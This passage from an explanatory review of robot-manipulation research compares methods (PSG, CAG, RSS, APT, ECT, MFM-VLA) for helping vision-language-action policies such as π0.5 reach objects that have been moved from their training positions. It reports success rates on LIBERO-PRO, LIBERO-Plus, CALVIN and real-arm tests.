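Large displacements were still very hard in the test with ten groceries. PSG reached the target in 67 of 143 episodes at 20 to 30 cm, up from 16, but in only 17 of 246 beyond 30 cm, up from none.

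### What PSG costs on familiar tasks

On the original LIBERO tasks, PSG lowered average success from 96.7% to 95.2%, or about 30 more failures in 2,000 episodes. Among the Spatial tasks, success fell most on the one with the bowl in the cabinet's top drawer, from 96% to 84%.

On LIBERO-Plus's Layout scenes, success fell from 85.8% to 82.5%, about 50 more failures in 1,525 scenes. Reach fell by less than a point, about 12 scenes, so most of the loss must have come after the gripper closed on the right object. PSG modifies the arm's movements throughout the episode, so it might disturb carrying and placing even when the approach didn't need correcting. Zhang and colleagues didn't test switching it off after the grasp.

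A correction for large swaps may not help with milder changes, such as those in Layout. π0.5 already reaches the target first in 94.5% of Layout scenes, which leaves PSG little room to improve the result.

### Strengthening the whole instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language*, aims to make policies follow their instructions more closely. It compares the usual velocity v with v₀, the velocity the network predicts without an instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

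ṽ = v + w(v − v₀).

Zhang and colleagues used w = 1.5, the value its developers recommend for π0.5. The difference v − v₀ contains everything the instruction contributes, including the signal for the object's current location and the pull towards its training location, so a single weight can't raise one and lower the other.

Whether CAG helps or hurts seems to depend on the object. With CAG, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. In most of the other 45, the gripper first closed on the butter, which the benchmark had put at the soup's training location. For the orange juice, CAG raised reaches from 14 to 47.

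CAG lowered average Position Reach slightly, from 62.6% to 61.1%. Success on familiar tasks fell much more, from 96.7% to 87.7%. Most of that drop came from the Long suite, where success on one task fell from 70% to 8%.

The comparison favours PSG somewhat, because the researchers tuned PSG partly on Position episodes and ran CAG at its default setting. CAG also does better at the problem it was designed for. On LIBERO-CF, which gives new instructions in familiar scenes, CAG raised Reach from 17.7% to 24.7%, although PSG scored 30.9%.

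### Retraining the policy

RSS, from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), combines a fine-tuned π0.5 with guidance that strengthens the influence of language. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it had a Reach of 78.8% and a success rate of 54.8% on Object, the best of any method they ran. It reached the salad dressing, BBQ sauce and tomato sauce almost every time, where PSG failed.

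It averaged 46.1% success across the three suites, barely above PSG's 44.7%, because it did worse on Goal. It kept its performance elsewhere, with 85.4% on LIBERO-Plus's Layout scenes and a reported 96.6% on the original tasks.

RSS also strengthens language as a whole, but unlike CAG, it doesn't increase returns to the old location. Fine-tuning may have changed the instruction's effect, so that amplifying it no longer pulls the arm there. Nobody has tested RSS's training and its guidance separately on moved objects, so it isn't clear which produces the gain.

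APT, short for action expert pretraining, is less successful here. It keeps a different vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, frozen and trains the part that produces actions. Its Object Reach was 12.4%, and ten of those points came from the cream cheese. Its average Position Reach was 54.9%, below π0.5's 62.6%. APT doesn't start from π0.5, so this gap doesn't show that its training made anything worse. APT followed changed instructions better, with a Reach of 50.1% under the Task perturbation compared with π0.5's 44.6%.

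Chen and colleagues propose Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which adds demonstrations where the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different. In LIBERO, they mirror or shift a recorded scene, transform the path of the robot's hand to match, and have a controller carry out the new path in the simulator. They keep only the runs that complete the task.

ECT also changes how training uses those examples. Each update includes a demonstration and its altered counterpart together, and minimises

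L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′),

where s and s′ are the two scenes, a and a′ are the movements they require, ℓ is the shared instruction and L is the ordinary imitation loss. A network that chose its movement from ℓ alone would do badly on at least one of the two.

Varying the movement works only if the network can tell from the image which movement to make. The researchers first mirrored the Object scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, presumably because the network couldn't distinguish the original scenes from the mirrored ones. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, made the scenes easier to tell apart and restored the policy's performance.

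The table gives π0.5's success rates under the Position perturbation after training with a fixed language model. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| ECT demonstrations, ordinary sampling | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| ECT demonstrations, trained in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

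Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. Pairing them added two to five points on three suites and nothing on Object. On CALVIN, whose original demonstrations already include such pairs, pairing raised the share of sequences in which π0.5 completed all five tasks from 57.6% to 75.6%, although that comparison used one training run per method.

ECT also worked on the real UR5e arm with the same number of demonstrations, 400, spread over four table layouts instead of one. Success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 30 of 40, or 35 of 40 with pairing. At the training positions, it fell from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

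The new demonstrations also helped GR00T-N1.7, though much less on Object than on the other suites. The better of two versions trained on them succeeded in 38.2% of Spatial episodes, up from 1.2%, and in 7.0% of Object episodes, up from zero.

A policy trained with ECT learns only the distinctions in the new demonstrations. These vary where objects are placed, but the bowl is the object to pick up in every Spatial task, and the trained policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

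Zhang and colleagues also cite PerturBot, a 2026 method that trains policies on perturbations to break shortcuts, but they didn't test it.

### Letting another model find the object

MFM-VLA, a system by Zheng and colleagues, uses the policy for delicate movements and a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to find the object. GPT-6 Astra marks the object and its destination in the overview image. The robot then moves its wrist camera to get a second view, and GPT-6 Astra marks the same points there. Because both cameras are calibrated, the system can calculate the points' 3D positions without a depth sensor.

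A conventional controller moves the open gripper to a spot above the object. The policy, a retrained π0.5, then grasps and lifts it. GPT-6 Astra checks whether the gripper holds the right object and can trigger up to two more attempts if it doesn't. The policy starts carrying the object, the controller takes over if progress stalls, and the policy puts the object down.

Across LIBERO-PRO's four suites, success under the Position perturbation rose from 22.2% to 47.5%. Adding programs written for particular tasks, such as pushing a plate, raised it to 80.5%.

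Locating the object accounts for only part of the first gain. In a smaller test with 200 Position episodes, the unmodified π0.5 succeeded 20.5% of the time and the retrained one 39.5%, both without outside help. The full system reached 56.5%. The new training data included 2,128 trajectories with spatial changes, which may be why retraining alone helped so much.

Outside help can also lower success. When the system assisted the original π0.5 in every episode, success rose under the Position perturbation but fell from 92.5% to 66.0% with reworded instructions and from 81.0% to 50.0% with altered objects. Overall success fell from 55.5% to 52.9%.

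Zheng and colleagues therefore added a router that chooses when the policy gets help. It tests both modes on five start states per task, then uses the better one for the whole suite. LIBERO-PRO has a separate suite for each kind of change, so the router in effect has advance information about whether objects have moved. A robot outside the benchmark would have to detect that itself, and the published scores don't show how well it could.

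The system's success also depends heavily on how precisely the outside model locates objects. Episodes that used assistance succeeded 73.6% of the time with GPT-6 Astra (median horizontal error 0.16 cm), 38.0% with Qwen3-VL-30B (2.25 cm) and 29.6% with Kimi K3 (22.94 cm). But accurate vision wasn't enough by itself. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly, it lifted the right object in 32.7% of episodes but completed only 3.5% of tasks within the normal time limit.

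Unlike PSG, this approach can help a policy that has no usable location signal. In a simulated task where two arms pass a cube between them, π0's success with a moved cube rose from zero to 92% in 50 episodes, without retraining. On a real arm handling laboratory glassware, average success with moved targets rose from 8.8% to 55.6% across eight single-step tasks, with 20 trials per task.

Vo and colleagues' object-centred method for cluttered tables also separates finding the object from moving the arm. They tested it on a real arm, so it has no score comparable to those from LIBERO-PRO.

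### Comparing the corrections

The table gives success rates under the Position perturbation. Averages cover the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, except MFM-VLA's, which also includes the much harder Long suite. The baseline is π0.5's average in the same researchers' tests.

| Correction | What it requires | Object | Average | Baseline average | Like for like with PSG? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
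| PSG | about 50% more time per replan | 40.8% | 44.7% | 31.7% | – |
| CAG | slightly less extra time than PSG | 16.4% | 29.6% | 31.7% | yes, at its default setting |
| RSS | fine-tuned π0.5 and guidance | 54.8% | 46.1% | 31.7% | yes |
| APT | a separately trained policy | 10.6% | 18.8% | 31.7% | same test, different base model |
| ECT, language model fixed | new demonstrations and training | 70.8% | 66.9% | 44.1% | no, the baseline is also retrained |
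| ECT, all weights trained | new demonstrations and training | 40.8% | 49.8% | 33.0% | no, separate test runs |
| MFM-VLA | retraining, GPT-6 Astra, calibrated cameras and a controller | not reported | 47.5% | 22.2% | no, four suites |

ECT has the highest average in the table, but part of its lead comes from a stronger baseline. With the language model fixed, π0.5 succeeds 44.1% of the time before training on any new demonstrations, about the same as PSG achieves with the released network. Over its own baseline, ECT gained 22.8 points with the language model fixed and 16.8 with all weights trained, while PSG gained 13.0 over its baseline.

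Of the corrections that raised average success, PSG is the easiest to try on a policy like π0.5 because it needs no new data or training. ECT makes more sense for developers who can collect or generate varied demonstrations. Nobody has combined the two, so it isn't known whether PSG would still help a policy that no longer relies on the old location.

### How much of the failure is aim?

To estimate how much π0.5 could improve with better aim, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment they call an oracle push. They kept PSG's removal of the direct effect but replaced the grounding effect with a fixed-size push towards the object's true position. They tested this on the 100 Goal episodes in which the target had moved more than 30 cm.

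| Policy | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 24% | 6% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 50% | 13% |
| π0.5 with the push | 81% | 18% |

The unmodified policy missed the target in 76 episodes, and the push recovered 57 of them. So most misses at this distance come from the arm heading the wrong way, and PSG's own signal corrects fewer than half of those. A larger push might have recovered some of the remaining 19 misses, but an arm moving straight to the object could also hit something on the way.

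With the push, the gripper first closed on the target in 81 episodes, but the policy completed the task in only 18. The wine bottle accounts for much of this gap, at least with PSG. PSG reached the bottle in 39 of its 50 episodes at these distances, up from 18, but still never completed the task.

The bottle scenes may be unusually hard to finish, since RSS and APT completed the task at only one of the five positions, in one and three out of ten episodes respectively. The gripper might have closed on the bottle at an angle that made it impossible to lift or place, but the published results don't show what happened after the grasp.

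Many of the failures that remain under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation also happen after the arm reaches the target. When it reached the target, π0.5 with PSG completed 78% of Object tasks but only 46% of Goal tasks. It reached the target and then failed in 236 Goal episodes, 149 of them on tasks that no method in the comparison ever completed.
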